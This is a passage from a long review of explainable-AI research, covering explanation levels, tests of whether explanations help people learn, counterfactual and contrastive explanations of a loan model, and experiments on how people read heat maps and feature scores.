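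Separating explanation from the rewards removes one source of error, the incentive to please. But meta-explanations rely on the same kinds of interpretation methods as reactive explanations, and those methods can be wrong even without that incentive. Liao and Varshney warned, for example, that surrogate models such as LIME may be unfaithful.

Some parts of a meta-explanation are more reliable than others. If the car chooses its answers from a fixed list, ordinary software can record exactly which answer it chose and which rule it applied. An explanation of how a neural network came to predict that the pedestrian would wait is much less certain. A listener who gets both in one answer may trust the explanation of the prediction as much as the record.

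Meta-explanation may also not reach the people who need it. Dazeley and colleagues place it outside the normal conversation, for people who want to go deeper, but those who have accepted a false explanation have no obvious reason to ask for more. Companies that use deceptive systems would rather keep the process hidden, so Dazeley and colleagues expect that governments would have to require disclosure, though they add that some governments may be unwilling to reveal their own systems.

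Engineers could test the explanation more directly by replaying the recorded scene in a simulator and changing only the car's prediction, from the pedestrian waiting to the pedestrian walking on. If the car still doesn't brake, the prediction that she would wait can't be the whole explanation. With emergency braking turned off, this test might well show that the investigator had accepted a false answer.

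### How much of this exists?

Dazeley and colleagues didn't build the system they describe or test it on anyone, and they say an implementation is well beyond the scope of their paper. The closest existing work they discuss is by Neerincx and colleagues, who divide the process into generating an explanation, communicating it and checking how the user receives it. That work covers only the reactive and disposition levels.

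*A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) proposes a different scale of explanations. Its Level 4 requires a system that lets people refine their questions and adapts to their vocabulary, and the paper reported no known system that could do so. Researchers have since built parts of such a system. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) presents a system that can hold free-form conversations about static explanations. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes one in which a language model matches a user's question to a suitable explanation method. The paper also studies whether talking to the system helps people correct their misunderstandings, which is similar to the second stage of the conversation that Dazeley and colleagues describe.

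These systems make it easier to question an explanation, but a conversational interface can't supply a social or cultural explanation unless an underlying component records how beliefs and norms affected the decision. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) separately criticizes much of this research for still treating conversation as a way to deliver explanations, although timing, tone and the repair of misunderstandings also affect what people take from them.

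Similar terminology can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025) tests four "levels of explanation" for a robot, but they differ only in how detailed they are and whether they include a justification. The study therefore provides little evidence about Dazeley and colleagues' levels.

### Which levels apply to language-model agents?

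In 2021, Dazeley and colleagues considered the vast majority of AI approaches purely reactive. That description fits less well for today's language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks, often using tools such as a calendar or a web browser.

In one of Dazeley and colleagues' examples, a user asks a digital assistant why it moved a meeting, and the assistant replies that it believed the user wouldn't want to get up early after watching a late football match. Suppose a language-model agent gave this answer.

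The reactive level applies because the agent was responding to text such as the calendar entries. The disposition level also applies. An agent's goals are partly written in its instructions, and some agents save notes from earlier tasks, so a developer can read part of what motivated the decision. Tendencies the model acquired in training are much harder to inspect.

The social level is more doubtful. In Dazeley and colleagues' design, a separate component models other people, and an explanation can trace its influence. A language model has no obvious equivalent. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of AI assistants which concludes that language models lack explicit representations of human mental states. The model may still predict accurately what the user would want, and the prediction may affect what it does. But the sentence "I believed you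 would be tired" in its explanation isn't evidence that such a prediction affected its action. The cultural level raises the same difficulty, because an agent can follow the customs of an office without a separate record of what its colleagues expect.

A meta-explanation is even harder to provide. The agent can write a convincing account of how it chose its answer, but the same trained model produces both the account and the answer. The account therefore doesn't meet Dazeley and colleagues' condition that a meta-explanation be separate from the system's learning and rewards.

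As with the car, a developer could test the claim by changing the situation. They could delete the football match from the calendar and run the task again several times, since the agent may not behave identically each time. If the agent moves the meeting just as often, the match probably wasn't the reason.

### Judging an explanation by what people learn

Donald Michie, an AI researcher, proposed a different kind of standard in 1988. He was concerned with what a person can do after a machine has taught them what it learned. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe his three criteria:

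- A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data.
- A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as explicit rules.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

Michie's "strong" criterion concerns symbols, not the goals and norms in Dazeley and colleagues' strong explanations. His ultra-strong criterion is the more useful comparison, because an explanation can't meet it just by satisfying people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about machines that make scientific discoveries, and recommends testing whether people can use an explanation correctly.

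Muggleton and colleagues tested the criterion with inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples and background facts. A typical rule might be that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. The rule is itself the model, so participants who read it see exactly what the machine learned. A rule describing a neural network would usually be an approximation.

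The first experiment examined what makes rules easier to understand. Seventy-eight cognitive science students read rules for four family relationships and answered seven questions about each. Some saw familiar words such as "father" and "mother", while others saw meaningless labels. Students who correctly named the relationship a rule described also answered more questions correctly. For "ancestor", the hardest concept, they averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. Naming a rule may have helped students apply it, but Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that being able to apply it may instead have made it easier to name.

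Defining an extra concept can shorten a set of rules, but it made no general difference to students' scores. Great-grandparent, for example, takes eight rules if they mention only fathers and mothers, but three if they also define "parent". The extra definition produced a marginal improvement for great-grandparent, but only among students who saw meaningless labels and didn't have to name the concept until after the questions.

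The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent problem as fictional chemistry and recruited 43 students with a good background in logic and Prolog, the programming language in which the rules were written. One group of 22 first studied examples and tried to work out the rule, but only one student succeeded. The 21 who failed averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, then 5.24 after reading the rules the machine had learned.

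Practice could account for some of that improvement, because these students took the test twice. The other group of 21 read the rules immediately and took it once, averaging 4.33. That is 2.57 points above the students who had seen only examples, so the rules themselves probably account for most of the improvement. However, all of these students already knew how to read such rules, and loan applicants usually don't.

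### When explanations make people worse

Rules that a machine has learned correctly can still be bad for teaching. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure the effect of an explanation as a difference in performance:

effect = average score with the explanation − average score from examples alone

If the result is negative, the explanation did harm. Three trials with noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, perhaps because the adults already knew the game and the schoolchildren were overwhelmed. Ai and colleagues then disguised the game as the Island Game, which has the same structure but has players compete for territories and resources.

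They recruited 90 people online and analysed 58 whose initial performance was middling, with 29 in each group. Both groups saw the correct moves during training. One also received explanations, in words and pictures, based on rules that the machine had learned. The results depended on how many moves the player needed to win:

| Position | Result of the explanations |
| --- | --- |
| Win in one move | No significant benefit |
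| Win in two moves | Better performance than learning from examples alone |
| Win in three moves | Worse performance than before the explanations |

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". An explanation helps when people can take in the rule and applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule saved no effort. The two-move rule gave players a useful shortcut, which was to create two threats at once while leaving the opponent none. The three-move rule had seven parts when written out in full, and participants' descriptions of their strategies suggested they could manage only two to four.

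The window is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it independently, because the estimate of what people could manage came from the same participants. A smaller trial with students was inconclusive. The researchers suggest teaching complicated strategies in smaller steps. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) develops this idea by letting learners reuse concepts they have mastered.

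Language models may be well suited to turning such rules into plain English. In 2025, Ai and colleagues used one group of models to interpret and explain learned rules, and another to judge the explanations. Participants had to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. If there are eight possible faults, a test that divides them four and four scores 1, while one that separates a single fault from the other seven scores about 0.54. After training on circuits, participants also had to apply the strategy to water pipes and to searching an ordered list.

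The judging models rated the generated explanations above hand-written templates from earlier experiments, even though those templates had helped people learn. In the human trial, the generated explanations gave no advantage over learning without explanations. Short explanations written by experts helped, but only for learners who started with higher scores. The results are exploratory, but they are a good reason not to substitute a model's rating of an explanation for a test with people.

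### Applying the test to the car

Michie's criterion measures whether people get better at a task, so it suits some explanations better than others. A loan applicant, for example, doesn't want to learn how to approve loans. The criterion also doesn't measure faithfulness. The experts' explanations of circuit testing helped because they taught a good strategy, and they could have done so whether or not a machine followed it.

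Dazeley and colleagues' proposal would still benefit from a test of this kind. One group could watch recordings of a self-driving car at crossings, while a second group watched the same recordings and could also question the car. Both groups would then predict what the car would do in new situations. If the second group did no better, the conversations wouldn't have taught them much about the car's behaviour, even if everyone had reached quiescence.

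The choice of situations would matter. A car that doesn't yield when it has right of way and a car that can't brake in an emergency may both drive on when a pedestrian steps out. To show whether people had learned the real reason, the test would need to include a crossing where the pedestrian has right of way and the car detects her late.

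## Which technical method answers which question?

A bank explaining its loan model could give an applicant feature scores, a counterfactual, a rule or a list of similar cases. These could all be accurate and still give her different information, so someone has to decide which to compute. Some frameworks for making that decision start with the question a person asks, and others start with the reasoning errors people are prone to or with their role.

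### Starting from the question

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a bank of questions that users might ask, drawing on interviews with 20 user-experience and design practitioners. (This is Sarah Miller, not the Miller who surveyed human explanation.) The bank has more than 50 questions in nine categories, as *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* describes. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, then suggested ways of answering each category. The loan questions below are invented, but the answers follow their guide:

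| Category | A loan question | Suggested answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How | How does the model judge applications in general? | Overall feature scores, rules or a decision tree |
| Why | Why did it decline me? | The features that mattered most, a rule I fit, or similar applicants it declined |
| Why not | Why didn't it approve me? | Changes needed for approval, or typical approved applicants |
| How to be that | What could I change to be approved? | Features that would alter the result, or near-identical applicants it approved |
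| How to still be this | How much more could an approved applicant borrow? | Ranges or rules that guarantee the same result |
| What if | What if I repaid £20,000? | The model's output for the changed input |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy, uncertainty and known limitations |
| Data | Whose loans did it learn from? | Documentation of the training data |
| Output | What does the bank use the score for? | Documentation of what the output covers |

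The last three categories mostly call for ordinary documentation. A bank could have an excellent explanation algorithm and still be unable to answer them.

Liao and colleagues took the matches from surveys of explanation methods and revised them after feedback from five data scientists and XAI researchers. They favoured methods already available in software toolkits, so the guide reflects what developers can readily compute as well as what people ask. They present it only as a suggestion.

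They also tried the approach with a team building a system to predict emergencies such as unplanned hospital admissions. The team asked nine doctors and research nurses what questions the system would have to answer, and collected 54. Each participant asked between 3 and 12 questions, and the one who asked 12 had a lot of experience with AI. People who know less about AI may have needs they can't yet express as questions.

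The reason behind a question can matter more than its category. The same participant asked which algorithm made the predictions. "A recurrent neural network" would have been a correct answer, but she wanted to know what the system might miss because of that choice, so she could judge when to trust her own experience instead. The interviewers therefore also asked people why they wanted to know something and what a good answer would look like.

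She also asked what had been done for similar patients who did well. Liao and colleagues class this as a "how to be that" question and suggest answering it with counterfactuals. But a counterfactual only shows which changes to the inputs would lower the predicted risk. If the model relied on past admissions, the counterfactual might show a lower risk for a patient with fewer of them, which a doctor can't change. She would still need evidence about which treatments work.

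In this process, users supplied the questions, and researchers and data scientists matched them to methods. Collecting questions shows what people want to know, but not whether the suggested method answers their questions. The question bank also had gaps, perhaps because its questions came from designers. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) reports that people using an AI system repeatedly raised needs the bank had missed, and adds 11 questions to cover them.

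### Starting from reasoning errors

A person's question may not reveal what help they need. A doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis might ask only for evidence that supports it. *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) therefore starts with how people reason and where they go wrong.

Their framework links explanations to what a person is trying to work out, and a companion paper, *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019), gives examples. Someone looking for a cause needs a "why not" or "how to" explanation, because these narrow down the possible causes. Someone trying to learn how a system generally behaves needs similar and dissimilar cases, probabilities or the boundaries of its rules.

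Wang and colleagues also match explanations to four biases that affect medical decisions:

| Bias | How it affects a diagnosis | Suggested explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representativeness | The patient resembles cases of one disease, so the doctor overlooks a better match | Typical patients for each diagnosis, with a measure of similarity |
| Availability | A memorable disease seems more common than it is | How often each diagnosis occurs in the data |
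| Anchoring | The doctor fixes on an early idea | Feature scores for several diagnoses, and changes that would overturn the leading one |
| Confirmation | The doctor looks only for supporting evidence | The patient's findings before the system's diagnosis |

Two of these suggestions need no new computation. The frequency of a diagnosis is roughly the value SHAP starts from before adding each feature's contribution. Showing the findings first only changes the order of the display, which usually starts with the output and its uncertainty. The idea comes from research on doctors, which found that experts tend to reason from the findings to a diagnosis, while novices often choose a diagnosis and then look for findings that fit.

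Wang and colleagues built the framework from a literature review and their own reasoning about how the ideas connect. According to Lim and colleagues, they first reviewed existing explanation techniques, then considered which theories would justify a need for them. They also meant the framework to expose unmet needs, but starting from existing methods makes it likely that they would find some reason to use each one.

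Lim and colleagues report another difficulty for any fixed matching. In earlier research, people who wanted to know how a mobile app would behave in a new situation could either ask "what if" or try the situation and then ask "why".

Wang and colleagues used this framework to design explanations for an intensive care diagnosis tool, which they trained on real patient records and invited 14 clinicians to try. In sessions of about 30 minutes, each clinician diagnosed one or two patients while thinking aloud. The clinicians' goals and their awareness of their own biases affected which explanations they used. However, Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the biases became weaker. That would require comparing diagnoses made with and without each explanation, including cases where the system is wrong, which they left out of their initial study.

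### Starting from the person

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) ask who needs an explanation, what needs explaining and how to deliver it. They divide people into developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects, the people a decision affects. They then compare methods by whether each explains one decision or the whole model, whether it describes behaviour or internal mechanisms, and how much model access and computing power it needs.

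Dhar and colleagues match feature attribution and surrogate models to developers and validators, and counterfactuals to operators, validators and subjects. They drew these matches from earlier research and illustrated the process with an imagined case, so no doctors or patients tried the results.

*Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) pursues a similar aim more formally. It proposes a function that takes a user and the properties they want from an explanation, and returns a method. The function is based on a review of published methods and their properties, so it can include methods that haven't been shown to help users in a trial.

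A person's role is a rough guide to what they need. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* points out that a doctor may want an overview of a system when first learning to use it, and the reasons for a particular prediction when treating a patient. Dhar and colleagues accept that one person can have several roles, but this doctor asks both questions in the same role.

The frameworks can also conflict. If the loan applicant asks "Why did you decline me?", Liao and colleagues' guide suggests feature scores, among other things. Dhar and colleagues' scheme reserves those scores for developers and validators and would give her a counterfactual instead. Both answers may be insufficient, as her next question shows.

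### "Why her and not me?"

Suppose the applicant has a friend who earns £35,000, owes £10,000 and has spent 9 years in her job. The loan model gives the friend 0.3 − 0.75 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.35, and the bank approves her. To compare them, a developer can subtract the friend's feature scores from the applicant's:

| | Applicant | Friend | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.15 |
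| Debt | −0.60 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Years in job | +0.40 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| **Final score** | **−0.80** | **0.35** | **−1.15** |

As with her colleague, the best short answer is debt. It accounts for 0.80 of the 1.15-point difference between them, or about 70%, although income has the largest score in the applicant's own column.

The subtraction also removes a problem with the original scores, which change when the bank compares applicants with a different group. In this model, the group's averages cancel out, so the differences between the two women's scores stay the same whichever group the bank uses. The applicant is in effect compared with the friend she chose. If a model's features interact, the averages may not cancel, and the developer would have to check whether the differences depend on the group.

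Liao and colleagues' guide comes close to this for "why not" questions by suggesting showing typical approved applicants. But an example on its own leaves the applicant to work out which differences mattered.

### When nobody names the comparison

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) try to infer an unspoken foil from the mistakes people commonly make.

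In one experiment, participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommends pilates, but many people would choose resistance training. An ordinary explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable. A contrastive explanation compares pilates with resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility.

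To produce this, the researchers trained one model on an exercise expert's choices and another on the choices of people without expertise. The second model predicts the likely mistake. They multiplied the features of both exercises by the expert model's weights and subtracted one set of results from the other, as in the loan example. A language model then put the remaining differences into words.

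Participants answered 5 questions alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and another 5 alone. Buçinca and colleagues analysed 628 people in five groups. The percentages below are for the final questions, adjusted for how well people did at the start:

| Help during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
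| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% |

People who saw the predicted mistake learned more than those who saw ordinary explanations, answering on average about 0.4 more of the five final questions correctly. The standardised effect was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60; p = 0.02 after correction for multiple comparisons).

It is less clear that predicting the mistake was what helped, because the advantage over a random comparison was smaller and might have been due to chance (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even the random exercises were fairly sensible, which would have made the two groups' explanations more alike. Alternatively, almost any comparison may encourage people to think harder.

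Asking people for their own choice first didn't produce significantly more learning than an ordinary explanation, even though that choice should have been the perfect foil. Participants who were asked also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw the predicted mistake. How competent people felt was not correlated with how much they learned.

The contrast didn't protect people from bad advice. The system was a simulation designed to be right 71.4% of the time. When it was wrong, participants followed it 58% of the time, whether they saw the ordinary explanation or the predicted contrast. Its wrong recommendations came with an even worse alternative, so the comparison may have made them look good.

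The comparison with no help also needs some caution, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% only from the groups that had help. This doesn't affect the comparison between explanations. The larger limit is that the experiment tested online workers on one task, immediately after practice. It measured whether they got better at choosing exercises, not whether they could predict the system's recommendations, so it provides little evidence about how well they understood the system.

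### What would have to change?

A counterfactual answers a different question from the comparison with the friend. The applicant's score is 0.8 below the threshold. Each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.03 and each £1,000 less debt adds 0.02, so either of these changes would bring her to zero:

- about £26,700 more income (0.8 ÷ 0.03 = 26.7)
- £40,000 less debt (0.8 ÷ 0.02 = 40)

Both counterfactuals are true of the model, but only the one about debt shows how she differs from her friend. If the bank sent her the one about income, she might conclude that her friend had a much higher salary.

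Which change is smallest depends on the measure. The change in income is smaller in pounds, but the change in debt is smaller as a proportion of her current figures, at 80% compared with 89%. Neither measure shows which change is easier for her. An algorithm could also combine changes, such as earning £10,000 more and owing £25,000 less.

Buçinca and colleagues distinguish counterfactual explanations, which explore how a small change in the input would lead to a different outcome, from contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, such as two treatments for one patient. They add that the distinction blurs when only two outcomes are possible. A loan decision has only two, which may be why "Why wasn't I approved?" and "What should I change?" seem to have the same answer.

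A counterfactual is also easy to misread as a rule or a plan. Someone who earns £60,000 and has 7 years in the job could be approved with a debt of £55,000, so "With a debt of £10,000, you would have been approved" does not set a limit for everyone. She also may not need to repay the full £40,000 before applying again. If repayment took four years and she stayed in her job, the extra years would add 0.4, and repaying £20,000 would be enough, provided the bank still used the same model.

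### How people reason from counterfactuals

Psychologists have found that people draw different inferences from causal and counterfactual explanations. In 2023, experiments by Celar and Byrne and by Warren and colleagues tested whether the difference matters for AI. Participants used a system that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. A causal explanation might be that John was over the limit because he drank many units, and the matching counterfactual would be that he would have been under it if he had drunk fewer.

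People who received counterfactuals reported more satisfaction and more trust in the system. Both kinds of explanation helped people predict the system's decisions, but counterfactuals helped no more than causes did. This may be because the two statements about John contain much the same information, since "fewer" doesn't specify how many. A counterfactual with an exact figure, such as the £10,000 debt, gives people more information about the model, but these results don't show how well people would use that information.

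Counterfactuals did have an advantage when people made their own decisions. Celar and Byrne found that when participants decided whether to drive, counterfactuals brought their choices closer to the system's recommendations. This is useful if the recommendations are good. But people can follow advice without understanding it, and the exercise experiment shows that they also follow it when it is wrong.

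These findings support giving the loan applicant a counterfactual when she wants to know what to do next, but not using counterfactuals as a general replacement for causal explanations. If she wants to predict how the bank would treat other people, a clear statement of the main causes may work just as well.

### The shortest exact explanation

Developers can explain the loan model exactly, but they usually have to approximate when they explain neural networks. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) describes a way to avoid the approximation for one type of network.

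In these networks, each neuron calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero unless the sum is positive. For any given input, some neurons are therefore on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, the whole network behaves like a linear formula, much like the loan model. The method uses this fact to answer "why":

1. Run the input through the network and record which neurons are on.
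2. Write a condition for each neuron. Together, the conditions describe every input that produces the same pattern.
3. Add conditions under which the chosen output beats all the others.
4. Remove any condition that the others already imply.

To answer "why not", the method first checks whether the alternative output is possible with the same pattern. If it is, the explanation is the inequality by which the actual output won. Otherwise, the method switches one neuron, then two, and so on, until it finds a pattern that allows the alternative. It then reports the conditions that separate the two patterns.

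Woods and colleagues want explanations to have "loveliness", meaning that users find them satisfying. They treat the smallest complete explanation as a good way to achieve this, since it gives just enough information to account for the decision.

The loan model shows why smallest and most satisfying can differ. It has only one linear formula, so the method would give the applicant the same explanation whether she asked "why" or "why not":

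0.03 × income − 0.02 × debt + 0.10 × years < 1.4

The formula is the shortest statement that covers the decision exactly, but she already couldn't use it. It contains every feature and doesn't single out debt.

This is harder in real networks, where every condition may involve every input and the number of conditions grows with the number of neurons. The search for a "why not" answer can also take exponentially longer as the network grows, although Woods and colleagues expect it to finish quickly in practice. The search finds the alternative that switches the fewest neurons, which may not be the one that requires the smallest change in someone's circumstances.

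Woods and colleagues suggest giving a range for each input instead. This would be easier to read but is practical only when there are few inputs. Ranges can also mislead if people read them separately. Among applicants with 7 years in the job, the loan model approves some who earn £30,000 and some who owe £50,000, but it declines anyone with both that income and that debt.

The paper discusses these explanations only in theory and doesn't test them on people. Woods and colleagues call the results "arguably not very satisfying" because the conditions are so numerous and complex. They propose asking users and regulators, for example in shipping, whether such explanations are suitable.

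## How do people read feature weights, rules and heat maps?

An explanation of a model usually leaves something out, and people tend to fill the gap by assuming the model decides as they would. If that assumption is wrong, they misunderstand the model even though everything they read was true.

Suppose the loan applicant sees that her low income took 0.9 points off her score. She may conclude that the bank thinks she can't afford the repayments, and apply for a smaller loan. But the size of the loan isn't one of the model's inputs, so she scores −0.8 again. The figure of −0.9 was correct, but the reason about repayments was her own inference.

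### Filling in the missing link

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, trace such misreadings to folk concepts of behaviour, the everyday categories people use to explain what others do. Following theories such as Malle's, they argue that people look for a causal chain in which something in the situation affects how the system represents that situation, and the representation leads to a decision. People also understand each cause by contrast with a case in which it was different.

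In their example, a self-driving car with debris on its camera passes a 20 km/h sign. The car reads the sign as 50 km/h, speeds up, hits a bump it couldn't have detected, and crashes into a wall. The sign and the debris caused the car's representation that the limit was 50 km/h. The bump is an external cause because it changed the outcome without changing that representation.

Most explanation methods supply only part of this chain:

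| Explanation | What it provides | What the reader has to guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighted words | The part of the input that mattered | What the model took the words to mean, and which change would matter |
| A concept the network detected | What the model represented | What in the input led to it |
| A similar training case | A comparison | Which shared features mattered, and what the model made of them |
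| A generated sentence | What the model supposedly represented | What in the input led to it |

Suppose a model rates the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and highlights "Mexican". One reader might think the model responds to nationalities and wonder what it would do with "Best Indian". Another might think it responds to kinds of food and wonder about "Best fish". The highlight fits both ideas, so neither reader will notice a mistake until the model does something unexpected.

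In another example, a network classifies a cat in a photograph as a carnivore, and the explanation given is that it detected whiskers. The photograph shows whiskers, so the reader assumes that the network detected those. But it may have misclassified blades of long grass as whiskers, in which case it could also classify a tortoise in long grass as a carnivore.

Jacovi and colleagues reached these conclusions by analysing the methods, without testing readers, so their examples show what mistakes people could make, but not how often they make them.

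They suggest that an explanation should state every link in the chain, and that people should be able to test their guesses by changing the input. They consider an explanation successful when a person can search reasonably hard for behavior that contradicts their idea of the system and find none. The loan applicant would discover her mistake as soon as she looked for somewhere to enter a smaller loan.

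This is a better test than quiescence, the point at which someone has no more questions, because it depends on the model's behaviour as well as the person's. But someone who tries only a few cases could still keep a false idea. Stating every link is also difficult, since neural networks often have no neat internal symbol for "whiskers" or "nationality". A sentence that supplies a missing link for the reader may therefore also be false.

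### Expecting the model to agree with you

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) turn a similar idea into a formula for how people read heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. They propose that people first expect the network to choose the same label they would choose themselves. People then compare the heat map with the one they would have drawn to justify each label, and shift their expectation towards the label whose map is more similar.

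In the formula, a reader's belief in a label after seeing the map is proportional to:

belief before the map × λ × e^(−λ × (1 − similarity))

Similarity is 1 when two maps highlight the same regions equally strongly, and 0 when they don't overlap at all. λ controls how quickly the match weakens as the maps become less alike. Dividing each label's result by the total for all the labels gives the final beliefs and cancels the λ at the front.

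Suppose someone sees a photograph of a dog-like animal and is 80% sure that the network called it a husky rather than a wolf. The heat map highlights the muzzle and the snow, which is close to what this person would have highlighted for "wolf". With made-up similarities and λ set to 4, the calculation is:

| | Husky | Wolf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief before the map | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 − similarity | 0.5 | 0.125 |
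| Distance (multiplied by 4) | 2 | 0.5 |
| e to the minus distance | 0.135 | 0.607 |
| Belief × match | 0.108 | 0.121 |
| Belief after the map | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The map favours "wolf" by about 4.5 to 1, just enough to outweigh the initial odds of 4 to 1 for "husky". A person who had been 95% sure of "husky" would still expect "husky" after seeing the same map.

The formula also implies that a very strange map may not change anyone's prediction. If the map highlights only a fence in the corner, it is equally unlike both of the reader's own maps, so the two matches cancel out and belief in "husky" stays at 80%. The reader might reasonably decide that the network is unreliable, but the formula cannot represent that conclusion.

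### Testing the theory on 89 images

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 images, of which the network had labelled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants chose which of two labels the network had given each image. A group of 41 saw only the images, and the researchers used their answers to measure what people believed before seeing a heat map. Another 46 saw the heat maps as well. Separate groups drew around the regions they considered important for each label, and the researchers compared the heat maps with these drawings.

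The paper's regression results give these average rates of correct prediction:

| | Without heat map | With heat map | Theory's prediction with heat map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network was wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |
| Network was right | 86% | 83% | 84% |

The maps helped people recognise the network's mistakes, raising accuracy on those images by about 14 points, but people still did slightly worse than someone guessing between two labels. On images the network got right, accuracy fell by about 3 points, although the paper doesn't test whether that fall is more than chance. Across all the images, accuracy rose by about 8 points, partly because the network had mislabelled two-thirds of them. For a network that was right nine times out of ten, the same averages would imply a loss of about 1 point (0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.3). On 33 of the 89 images, people did worse with the map.

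The theory's predictions for individual images correlated strongly with people's answers (ρ = 0.86). Some of that agreement comes from what people believed before they saw the map, which the researchers measured on the same images. Adding the comparison of maps reduced the mean squared error of the predictions by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). This comparison also worked better than a pixel-by-pixel one.

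The evidence that people expect the network to think like them is weaker. Without a map, participants chose the true label 73% of the time. They may have been projecting their own judgement onto the network, or they may have thought that image classifiers are usually right. Either would lead to the same answers when people find the images easy.

The drawing instructions also differed. Participants with the true label only had to enclose the object, while those with the wrong label had to enclose what they believed "the robot" had looked at. Because the method needs people to draw maps for every image, designers can't yet use it to check thousands of explanations.

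### Scores with and without a direction

People who see a bar chart of feature scores have to decide for themselves how to use it. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people do this by asking 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's outputs from five features, such as a wine's alcohol content and pH.

Some of the charts showed feature attributions, with bars pointing towards one label or the other. Others showed importance scores, which include only the features that supported the model's output and don't show what that output was. In these charts, a long bar for alcohol shows that alcohol mattered, but the reader has to work out which label it favoured.

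Students who saw attributions generally compared the bars on the two sides and chose the heavier one. Those who saw importance scores used several strategies:

- They remembered which label each feature had favoured before, gave the bars a direction and added them up.
- They looked at the features with the longest bars and recalled earlier cases with similar values.
- They looked for patterns in the bars alone, such as one label appearing whenever acidity mattered more than alcohol.
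- They ignored the bars and relied on a few features that had seemed useful in earlier cases.

In the third strategy, people read an importance score as if it were a fact about the wine. Alcohol can be important because the wine contains a lot of it or because it contains very little, and the bar may be equally long in both cases.

The researchers then tested 335 people online with wine, income or forest data. Everyone practised on ten cases per session, with feedback, before predicting new ones. These are the average rates of correct prediction, where guessing would score about 50%:

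| | Income | Forest | Wine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attributions visible | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Importance scores visible | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Practised with attributions, now hidden | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Practised with importance scores, now hidden | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| Never had an explanation | 68% | 58% | 61% |

People scored highest by far with attributions on the forest and wine data, but attributions nearly reveal the answer, because the side of the chart with more total weight usually matches the model's output. The high scores show that people can read the chart. When tested without attributions on the forest data, people who had practised with them did no better than people who had never seen any.

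Bin Rawshan and colleagues report a general trend for people to keep some benefit after they stop seeing the explanations. Their detailed tests support this in only one of six comparisons, the one for importance scores on the wine data.

### Inferring how each person reasoned

CoAX is also the name of a cognitive model, a program that imitates the steps of a person's reasoning. It assumes that people predict an output by recalling similar cases. Each remembered case has a weight, which in simplified form is:

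e^(−sensitivity × distance) ÷ √(time since the person saw it)

Closer and more recent cases count most, and a case four times as old as another counts half as much. Each of the students' strategies is a version of this process. The researchers fitted every version to each participant's 18 test answers and chose the one that matched best.

By this estimate, when importance scores were visible, 37–39% of participants assigned each bar a direction and added the bars up, which was the most accurate strategy. Another 22–35% ignored the explanation and did worst on average across the datasets. Only 3–7% relied on patterns in the bars alone. Random guessing was the best match for about 14% of participants in the whole study. An explanation's average result can therefore look poor partly because many people aren't using it.

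CoAX fitted individual answers better than standard machine-learning models did. When attributions were visible, it typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 73%, compared with 65% for the best alternative, a small neural network. But the neural network did better in that condition on a measure that penalises models with more adjustable parts (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better).

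Simulated participants also matched the pattern of real results, with a correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the simulations used strategies and settings inferred from the same people. On the income data, the simulated participants scored about 3 to 8 points below the real ones in every condition, a gap that correlation doesn't measure.

The researchers then used simulated participants to predict results for designs they hadn't tested:

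- **Practice:** More cases should help people predict without an explanation, up to a point. People who can see attributions should do well almost immediately.
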